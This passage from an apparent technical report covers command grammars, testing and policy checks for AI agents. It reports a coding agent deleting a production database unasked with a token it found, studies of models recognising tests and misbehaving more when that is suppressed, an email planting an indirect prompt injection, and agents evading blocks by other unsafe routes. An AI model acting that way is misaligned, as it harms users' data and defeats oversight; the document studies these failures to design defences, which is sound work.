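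Much of this objection is right. In OrderBench, 16.2% of cases had errors involving things that were not on the menu, even with the schema enforced. A grammar that listed the permitted additions for each dish would make many of these errors impossible to write, including the pineapple that Qwen3 put on a burger. With such a small menu, a grammar could even require an order marked as vegan to contain only vegan dishes. Some of the errors Li measured therefore resulted from a loose schema, and a firm could avoid them.

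With a tighter grammar, masking can also turn more visible errors into commands that are valid but wrong. If the mask rules out pineapple, the model may choose another topping, and the order then passes every check against the menu.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* describes a milder case with a GPT-5.6 model. Asked for an identifier for something whose name was a street address, the model wrote `888_7th_avenue`. This matched the name, but the software rejected it because identifiers had to begin with a letter. Identifiers such as `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task gave no rule for choosing among them, so masking would have made the model invent one. According to the same study, JSON Schema has no equivalent for some of the checks that the study's software ran across fields, such as requiring the main entity in an answer to appear in the list of entities.

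Refining the grammar won't enable a parser to tell whether a command fits the request, because the parser checks only the command. If suspending `mberg` is right today and suspending `martin` might be right next month, the language has to include both commands, so both are valid today. Likewise, an order for two bowls with avocado can be right for one customer and wrong for another.

A developer can partly solve this problem by building a new grammar for each request. If the list of usernames contained only the customer whose file the support worker had open, the assistant could not have suspended Keller. Most of the protection would then come from the software that reads the open file, which would in effect apply a policy rule and would fail whenever the worker had the wrong file open.

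Another option is to separate finding the customer from suspending the account. A FIND command returns every customer named Martin, each with a unique identifier, and SUSPEND accepts only those identifiers. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model first exchanges a name for an identifier. The models that could manage the extra call did at least as well as they did with the original schema. The model may still choose the wrong Martin, but the record will show that there were two.

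### Deleting a production database

In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to one well-formed request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups. Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which includes the request with the identifier shortened:

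```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request is in GraphQL, a formal query language in which a service publishes a typed schema of the operations it offers. A mutation is an operation that changes something, and the volume here was the storage that held the database. The operation existed, and the identifier belonged to a real volume. The agent had attached an access token it found on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's software ran the request just as it would have run one from a deployment script. The request would have passed DBA Labs' four checks, on grammar, types, authorisation and preconditions.

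Nobody had asked the agent to delete the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes what should have been a contained error in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. A grammar listing real identifiers would have allowed the request, since the volume existed. The request also didn't contain the word "production", so a person reading it would have had to look up the identifier to see what it referred to.

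Even somebody who knew that could have misjudged the effect. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, so anyone who had only used the dashboard would reasonably have expected the same of the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and final. Railway had documented this, and an employee quoted the warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April.

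PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Crane wrote that the call had deleted the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite. Both companies have an interest in how people assign the blame. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, which gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion but does not make one less likely.

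The case is an imperfect test of formal interfaces because the agent was not confined to one. It could search the machine for a token and send its own requests, so it bypassed the narrower tools that Railway offers to agents. Even if an agent is limited to one set of these tools, and one of them can delete a volume, the agent can give it the wrong volume and the call will be valid. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with that set because the tools are predefined. Railway's own assistant has a more convincing safeguard, since it holds every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it.

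## Testing the interface and the model behind it

An assistant that works through a formal command interface has two parts that can fail, and they need different tests. The execution layer should do the same thing every time it receives the same command, account data and principal. The model translates the support worker's request into a command, and it can produce different commands from the same request on different runs, so a test can only estimate how often it gets the translation wrong. A single pass rate for the whole assistant mixes the two parts and is of little use to an auditor.

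### Testing the execution layer

The simplest test uses one list of commands that the parser must accept, each with its expected parse tree, and another of strings that it must refuse. For the suspension language, the second list would include the command with IMMEDIATELY in it, a command cut off before the semicolon and a command with an 81-character reason. Developers also need valid commands that a later check should stop, such as one to suspend an account that is already suspended. After each refusal, the test should compare the account data with an earlier copy, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.

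Such lists contain only what somebody thought of, but a program can use a grammar to generate more. It starts at the top rule and chooses at random wherever the grammar allows more than one option, so every string it produces is valid. *ToFu* (2026), a system for testing agents' tools, does much the same with schemas, filling in nested objects and choosing values for restricted fields from those the schema lists.

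For a small language, the program can write out every command. Two optional clauses give four shapes. If the firm has 1,000 users and allows only five fixed reasons, there are 1,000 usernames, 6 choices for the reason (one of the five, or none) and 2 for billing:

1,000 × 6 × 2 = 12,000 commands

A test machine that takes a hundredth of a second per command can run all 12,000 in two minutes. If the reason is instead free text of up to 80 characters, the field has more than 10^157 possible values, even with plain English characters, so developers can only test a sample. This is a good argument for a fixed list of reasons. Even with the list, running each command once doesn't cover every case, because the result also depends on who is asking and on the state of the account. There are also 144 million ordered pairs of commands, so nobody will test every sequence.

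The parser also needs to be tested with commands it should reject. A program can generate these by deleting a word or repeating a clause in valid commands, which *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) calls mutation-based fuzzing. Some altered commands are still valid (removing the whole NOTIFY BILLING clause leaves a valid suspension), so the test needs a separate way to determine whether the parser should accept each one. The one-line regular expression for the suspension language could do this, preferably if someone other than the parser's author wrote it.

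### Properties instead of examples

Nobody can write down the expected result of each of thousands of generated commands, so property-based tests check rules that must hold for all of them. For example, a command without the billing clause never sends billing a message, and a suspension changes no account except the one it names. *Teralizer* (2025) illustrates the advantage with a function that returns the absolute value of a number. If a programmer mistakenly changes the condition "x is at least 0" to "x equals 0", a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes, but a test that tries many numbers and requires that the result is never negative fails at the first positive one.

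Researchers compare test suites by injecting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. *Etna* (2026), a platform for evaluating property-based testing, uses this measure because running more of the code does not always find more bugs. The evidence for property-based tests is mixed. In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026), automatically generated property tests caught more injected faults than tests from EvoSuite, which use fixed examples, although both suites reached almost the same faults. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examined four modules that already had handwritten tests, and of 366 injected faults, the property tests caught only 3 that the handwritten tests missed. In some property tests, the expected result changed along with the fault, so the test could not detect it. Correcting this in one module raised the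 number of faults caught by the same 13 tests from 12 to 21.

A natural test for a command language can miss parser bugs. The test parses a command, prints it in canonical form, parses it again and checks that the two trees match. Suppose the parser silently drops NOTIFY BILLING. The first tree has no billing clause, so the printed command has none either, and the second tree matches the first. The test passes on all 12,000 generated commands. To catch the bug, the test must compare the tree with the choices made in generating the command, since those choices include whether to add the clause.

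### Dry runs

In a dry run, the execution layer parses and checks a command as usual, then reports the changes it would make and stops, so developers can try commands against real account data. The report should come from the same code that makes the changes, because a separate routine that predicts them could get them wrong. The software can make the changes inside a database transaction and then roll it back. A message sent to billing can't be rolled back, so the software has to hold outgoing messages until the transaction commits.

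A dry run also shows effects that the command's text leaves out. A dry run of the request that deleted PocketOS's database could have printed the volume's name, its environment and a notice that deletion would be immediate.

The model receives only a description of each tool, so developers should test whether the tool behaves as described. ToolFuzz generates inputs to find cases where it doesn't. According to *PALADIN* (2025), ToolFuzz found over 20 times as many of these failures as methods based on prompting a model, across 32 tools from the LangChain framework and 35 custom tools.

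Many developers already test this half of the system. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional software tests in 87.3% of them. About half had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour or attack the agent, and 5.1% had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks. These figures cover what the repositories contain, not whether it works. In 152 projects, the agent could gain similar powers by several routes, and a check on one route might not cover another.

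### Testing the translation

The basic tool for testing the model is a stored request paired with the command it should produce. The test also needs to include the other information available to the assistant, since the right command often depends on it.

| Request | Context | Expected command |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspend Martin's account over the chargeback risk" | Martin Berg's file is open | `SUSPEND USER 'mberg' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;` |
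| "Suspend Martin's account over the chargeback risk" | no file is open | `ASK` with any sensible question |
| "Tell billing about Martin, but leave the account open" | Martin Berg's file is open | `NO ACTION` with any accurate reason |

The test puts the model's command into canonical form before comparing it with the stored one, so extra spaces don't count as errors. Free text needs a looser rule, as in the last two rows. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns against removing fields from the comparison just to improve the score. The order of fields in a JSON object may not matter, but a different account identifier usually does.

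Checking every command is also useful, even when the final state is correct. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models planning tasks in English and checked each action against a hidden formal model. They distinguished malformed calls from well-formed calls that were impossible in the current state. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when models wrote out the whole plan in advance. When models acted step by step, the best setup solved 40%, and most failed runs ended in a well-formed action that was impossible at that moment. The models recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. These rates are probably out of date, since at least one of the four models was a small one from early 2025, but a test suite with no impossible requests would have missed the models' failure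 to recognise them.

Writing pairs by hand is slow. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) used a model to generate them from tool schemas, producing 337 scenarios from seven published sets of tools. A second model scored the expected calls at 0.91 out of 1 on average, but only 31.7% of the records were perfect, and wrong argument values were by far the most common fault. A person therefore has to check each expected command before anyone relies on it.

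*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing, which needs no answer key because it checks whether results relate to each other as they should. If a tester rewords a request, the command should stay the same, and if the tester replaces one customer with another throughout, only the username should change. Rewording is worth testing because Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that many of the 15 models they tested coped well with simulated technical faults but remained sensitive to paraphrases, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

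### The same request, run again

A stored pair that passes once may fail the next time, partly because the software draws each token at random. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. Some variation remains because rounding in the provider's hardware depends on details such as how many other requests it is handling. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the models allowed it and ran each task five times, but the models still often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

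An agent's commands vary more between runs than its outcomes do. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, which dropped to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. The final prose replies matched in fewer than 5% of comparisons, which is a strong reason to test the commands rather than the chat text. Yagubyan also found that variation in arguments did not predict failure, and calls it benign. That is plausible for search queries and the wording of emails, which made up much of the variation. I would not extend that conclusion to SUSPEND, because its arguments include the username.

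Finance has the most detailed studies, because its auditors often want to rerun a decision. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance and data-quality cases. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision on all three runs in 84% of the data-quality cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models and recorded the arguments as well:

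| Average agreement over three runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are harmless, but others change the information available to the model when it decides. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up earlier fixes in three runs. The first run used a slightly different search value and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs ended in "escalate", so a test that compared only the decisions would have shown perfect agreement.

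A stricter interface can make runs more alike, though part of the gain may come from how repetition is measured. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) forced two small models through a fixed sequence of steps, with one permitted tool at each. Exact repetition across 100 runs improved in one of four setups and got worse in two. The remaining variation came from a free-text plan the models wrote first, where "load_document" and "Load Document" counted as different. Repetition rose to between 98% and 100% once the software required the plan to fit a schema and logged the standard form instead of the model's wording.

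### How many trials are enough

A model that translates 300 test requests without an error could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the model mistranslates each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no errors in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n, which is 1% when n is 300.

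At an error rate of 1% per command, the chance of at least one error in 100 commands is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of an error in 100 commands at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests one run for a deterministic tool, 10 to 50 for the full loop of model and tools, and 20 to 50 for a regression test, which checks whether a change has made things worse. One run is enough for the tool, but a full loop that passes 50 runs without an error could still have an error rate of about 6%. At that rate, many customers could be wrongly suspended.

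All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and real use breaks both assumptions. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 trials. If the model always gets a particular request right or always gets it wrong, those trials provide only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound is nearer 10% than 1%. Errors also cluster. A billing fault may bring in fifty nearly identical requests in one afternoon, and a model that misreads one will probably misread most of them. Within a conversation, a wrong identifier from an early call can pass into every later call. Clustering makes the 63% figure unreliable, because the same average error rate may mean many days without errors and a few days with many. A firm can get a better estimate by sampling test requests from its own traffic, counting each distinct request once, and reporting separately on rare requests where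 mistakes are expensive.

### When something changes

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, grammar and surrounding software. Any change to these calls for a regression run, including a change by the provider that the firm may not have noticed. Khatchadourian advises recording the whole configuration and changing one component at a time, since otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a difference in results. If the grammar changes, the developer should first parse every stored answer with the new version, because some may no longer be valid. Even if all the answers parse, the model then needs retesting, since a new layout of the same operations can change how well it translates.

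Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts for these runs: pass, fail and inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict is useful because nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Bhardwaj calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, or 5,000 for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per run of a complex agent, each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Translating a single command is far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price 5,000 trials would cost about $150. In these experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance, cut the number needed by 78%.

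Past failures make good regression tests. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to rerun a recorded failure with new code at chosen points while the recording supplies everything else, including the model's replies. A developer who adds a check against suspending the wrong Martin can replay the original bad command and see whether the check stops it, without calling the model. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replays were identical 20 times in a row. This method tests only the new check, so fresh trials are needed to find out whether the model would still write the bad command.

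### Models that recognise a test

In any test of the translation, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each closed family did best, so current models are probably better still. Because the study asked the models directly, it shows that they can recognise a test, but not whether they think about it while working.

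Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they believed they were being tested. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer when asked afterwards does not reveal what it recognised while doing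 the task.

The objection doesn't apply to tests of a command interface's execution layer, because a parser works the same way whether or not it is being tested. It probably matters little for routine translation, where the model has no obvious reason to pick a different Martin during a test. It matters more for tests of whether the model refuses improper requests, and models seem to be more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability.

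The best remedy is to test the new model on copies of live requests. The execution layer can dry-run the resulting commands while the old model continues to serve the customer. The new model's first command is then based on exactly the input it would receive in use, but later inputs can differ. If the new model suspends an account in a dry run and then looks it up, the lookup will show the account as still active unless the firm also simulates the change.

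## Automatic rules applied before a command runs

Even when a command names the right customer, its effect depends on the state of the system when it runs. Suppose the assistant can also write `REFUND USER 'mberg' AMOUNT 80 ;`. The first time, the command returns an $80 overcharge to Martin Berg. If the assistant runs it again an hour later, the firm gives away $80. The two commands are identical in canonical form, so nobody who sees only the second one can tell that it is a mistake.

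Sterling gives a less obvious case from healthcare billing. Arizona's AHCCCS programme pays for a limited number of definitive drug tests, which identify specific drugs, and the limit depends on how long ago the patient last tested positive. David has gone more than 90 days without a positive test, so the programme covers three definitive tests in 90 days. He takes one on 23 March, and it is negative. On 26 March a cheaper test detects opioids, and his provider orders a definitive test to confirm the result. But the positive result has moved David to the tier for people who tested positive within the past 30 days, which allows one definitive test every seven days. He had one three days ago, so the programme won't pay. A billing agent that still had the old tier on file would approve the claim.

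People can predict a command's effect from its text and the current state, provided that nothing else changes the state first. The text alone is not enough. Nobody will look up the state for every command, but software can, usually by applying policy rules.

### How a rule reaches a decision

A policy rule works on the parsed command. It reads the operation, the arguments, the principal and the context, which is whatever else the harness knows, such as the time or the file the worker has open. It then returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or ask, which holds the command until a person decides. For the firm with two Martins, a rule in an invented notation might look like this:

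```
rule for SUSPEND USER
  deny   if principal is not in the support team
  deny   if context.ticket is missing
  ask    if username is not context.open_file
  allow  otherwise
```

The software applies the first line that fits. The support worker had Berg's file (`mberg`) open when the assistant wrote `SUSPEND USER 'martin'`, but `martin` was Keller's username. If the worker had a ticket, the rule would have returned "ask", giving the worker a chance to notice the mistake. Like a grammar built from the open file, the rule fails if the wrong file is open. It also prompts for confirmation needlessly whenever someone has a good reason to suspend a customer whose file is closed.

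The source of each value matters as much as the conditions. The username comes from the model, so the ticket and the open file must come from the harness. Otherwise the model could satisfy the second line by making up a ticket number. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in a bulk discount rule. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The rule can require a quantity of at least 50, but it can't check whether the customer wanted that many.

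### Three rule languages

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes rules with a trigger, such as a bank transfer, conditions to check, and an action to take if they are true. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of "allow" and "forbid" rules about a tool's arguments. *Cedar* (2024) presents a general language for access decisions, which Amazon has since applied to agents. Customers have been able to use it for tool calls since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

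| | AgentSpec | Progent | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a condition can test | anything a Python function can compute | comparisons and text patterns on arguments | principal, action, resource and context, without loops |
| Possible outcomes | ask the user, stop, run another action, or make the model reconsider | allow, or block and then return an error, ask the user or end the run | allow or deny |
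| If no rule applies | the command runs | the software blocks it | the software denies it |
| What software can establish about the rules | nothing in general | whether a new policy allows any call that the old one didn't | contradictions, conflicts and the effect of changes |

The third row matters most when a developer forgets to write a rule. If someone adds a DELETE USER command without one, AgentSpec lets it run, while Progent and Cedar block it. Support staff will soon complain if the command is always blocked, but nobody may notice if it runs without restriction.

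The last row follows from the first. An AgentSpec check can test anything a programmer can code, such as whether a script contacts a website outside an approved list, so the checks can't be analyzed in general, any more than other Python programs can. Progent and Cedar restrict their conditions so that software can translate a set of rules into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then search for a counterexample to a claim about the rules or prove that none exists.

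Progent needs this because a language model writes its policies. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. For each change from policy P to P′, the solver checks whether P′ allows any tool call that P does not, which is the containment check described earlier for grammars. If it does, the change needs approval. Otherwise, the change only narrows the policy and takes effect at once.

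In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list emailed by Alice. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. Reading those emails and posting to Slack would expand the agent's permissions, so the change needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, it can restrict posts to that name without asking. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If the model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects the new call, and the change needs approval before it takes effect.

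Cedar's analysis is more useful to people who maintain rules by hand. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule can never apply because it requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum. In another, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. This narrows the exception and so makes the rule more generous, although the change looks stricter. Under the new rule, an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product gets a discount that the old rule would have refused, and the analysis flags the new rule as more permissive.

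The designers of Cedar also modelled the language in Lean and proved important properties of its design, but it can still behave in ways a rule writer doesn't expect. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a rule produces an error, Cedar ignores that rule in its decision. Suppose a "forbid" rule blocks suspensions on low-priority tickets, and a ticket arrives without a priority. If the rule reads the missing field without first checking that it exists, Cedar ignores the rule, and a broader "permit" rule can let the suspension through. This is a good reason to run Cedar's validator, which compares rules with a schema before anyone uses them.

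### What the rules stopped in tests

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten AgentSpec rules on 750 risky requests to a coding agent. Their results by category add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with these totals if one excludes two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

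The rules did better on household robot tasks. Without them, the agent completed as many as 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories, and with them it completed none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average, in runs of 10 to 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that the language can express such rules, not that a firm would think of the right ones.

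Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. In these runs the software accepted every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well a model writes policies and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, which only matters if someone can refuse an expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the person had little to review.

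The case for the rule language Cedar is based instead on its speed and the ability to analyze its rules. *Cedar* reports that the language performs far better than two other open-source rule languages, but AWS's post on agents gives no figures for how many harmful actions the rules stop.

Automatic checks can also interfere with legitimate work. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, too short to notice, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Because the test was small, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 2.6%. For an assistant that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day, that would mean about 40 to 260 unnecessary interruptions a day.

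### Rules about sequences

A Cedar rule is applied to one request at a time, and its result doesn't depend on what happened before. That makes decisions easy to check later, but many rules firms care about involve several commands. A firm may want an approval before each suspension, a daily cap on refunds, or a ban on emailing outsiders after the assistant has opened a confidential file.

A finite automaton can enforce a simple rule about order, such as requiring a FIND before any SUSPEND. It needs two states, "nothing found yet" and "found". It starts in the first, moves to the second after a FIND, and refuses SUSPEND while it is still in the first. The software stores only the current state, not the whole history. An automaton can also enforce a cap on total refunds, but it needs many more states. With whole-dollar amounts and a cap of $5,000, it needs 5,001, one for each total from 0 to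 5,000. If the cap covers only the last 24 hours, the automaton also has to record when each refund happened.

Temporal logic is a more compact way to write such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a whole sequence of events. In the version below, G means "at every step" and O with a time limit means "at some point within that time before now":

G ( suspend(u) → O≤1h approved(u) )

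The assistant may suspend user u only if someone has approved the suspension of u within the past hour. Without the repeated u, an approval for Berg would also cover Keller.

Amazon released a language built on this kind of logic in August 2026. It is called Dogwood, and every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only after a matching approval. The same pattern works for suspensions:

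```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SuspendUser", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveSuspension"::response {
    input.username: context.input.username,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts, but timing can make these rules fail. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, and they give the same result in any test that sends transfers one at a time and waits for each to finish.

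AWS keeps this history separately for each session, and the customer's software decides when a session begins. If the software opens a new session for every conversation, a limit of ten suspensions per session doesn't limit the day's total. No condition can use history more than 24 hours old, so the customer has to enforce a monthly refund cap elsewhere.

Firms that use temporal conditions cannot check those rules with Cedar's analysis tools, which were part of its appeal. InfoQ reports that the tools do not support such conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. It seems sensible to keep as many rules as possible in plain Cedar and add temporal conditions only for requirements that depend on history.

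### Two agents and one budget

Sterling's main example shows how separate checks can fail even when each is correct. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Each checks only its own records, finds that its purchase fits the budget, and goes ahead, so together they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this a write skew, in which two changes are each valid for the state they started from but break a rule when both take effect.

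Agentic Redux, Sterling's design, prevents this by letting agents propose changes but not make them. A central adjudicator, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, has access to the whole state and handles one proposal at a time. In this example it would proceed as follows:

1. Agent A proposes to spend $45,000. The adjudicator works out what the total would be, finds that $45,000 is within the limit, and commits the change.
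2. Agent B proposes to spend $60,000. The total would now be $105,000, so the adjudicator rejects the proposal and logs which rule it would have broken.

If B's proposal arrives first, B gets the money and A does not. The limit holds either way.

The adjudicator is ordinary code rather than a model, despite its name. The suspension rule above checks a command, while the adjudicator computes the state that would result and checks it against a list of invariants, which are statements that must always be true. It can therefore catch bugs in the code that carries out a command. If that code adds a zero to a payment, the adjudicator detects the inflated total in the proposed state and does not commit it.

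Sterling's first theorem is that if the starting state satisfies every invariant, so does every state the system can reach. This is because only the adjudicator can change the state, and it commits a change only if the new state passes every check. The theorem holds even if the agents are faulty or malicious. The second theorem is that each decision produces exactly one log entry, and that nothing later alters that entry.

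Both theorems are about the state inside the software. If a payment provider mistakenly charges $145,000 for a purchase that the software recorded as $45,000, the invariant still holds in the software's records even though the firm is over its $100,000 budget. Sterling assumes that the harness records outside events faithfully. The theorems also assume that the invariants express the policy the firm wants. When the design includes a human supervisor, that person may override an invariant, but the log records the decision. Sterling wrote about a tenth of the appendix that contains the proofs, and a language model wrote the rest. Sterling found and corrected errors in earlier versions of some proofs.

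### Voting on a logged intention

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system from Meta that records each action before deciding whether to allow it. Four components communicate through a shared log:

- The driver calls the model and writes the proposed action to the log as an intention.
- One or more voters read the intention and add their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
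- The decider applies the current voting policy and writes either a commit or an abort.
- The executor runs committed intentions and logs the results.

Each component may write only certain kinds of log entry. The executor runs model-written code, so it is not permitted to write votes or commits. Auditors can also use the log to see which actions the system refused and any changes to the voting policy.

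Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with an unnamed model from 2024, and compared it with a recent frontier model that had no added protection:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule voter and model voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
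| Frontier model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rule voter stopped every attack that involved an action. The remaining 1.4% of attacks needed only a text reply, so the voter had no action to check. But the rules also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only half of its ordinary tasks. Adding a language model as a second voter solved most of this problem, because an action could then go ahead if either voter approved it.

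Letting the model voter overrule fixed rules gives up their main advantage, because an attacker who deceives the voter can then get past the rules too. This didn't happen in the test, but the rules came from a model that had studied the same agent's runs on the same benchmark, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Without any voters, the frontier model did better than either setup, although its training data may have included AgentDojo's attacks.

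Another limit that Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is that other programs can change the outside world between the vote and the execution. Suppose Berg has $80 of credit and a voter approves a command to deduct $80. If another program spends the credit first, the deduction leaves the balance at minus $80. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that voters cannot rely on what they observe outside the log. Voters can, however, check that the command contains its own safeguard, such as "deduct $80 only if the balance is still at least $80". The paper's design also covers only one agent at a time and leaves the coordination of several agents, which is Sterling's problem, to future work.

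### When the rules are wrong

The main objection to all of these systems is that they enforce rules as written, and people make mistakes when writing them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on handwritten policies being correct and complete. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's results might lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver now prevents this from happening unnoticed, but a person could still approve the change by mistake.

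Having a model write the rules doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write AgentSpec rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but they often covered only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. To prevent harmful spills, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For driving in fog or rain, it wrote a speed limit that applied only in the fast lane. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the speed limit mistake is easy to miss in review because the rule looks reasonable.

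An agent may also respond to a correct rule by finding another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Progent's results suggest that blocking need not reduce performance so much. Still, it gives firms a reason to measure how many tasks end well, since a system can block many commands and still leave customers without help.

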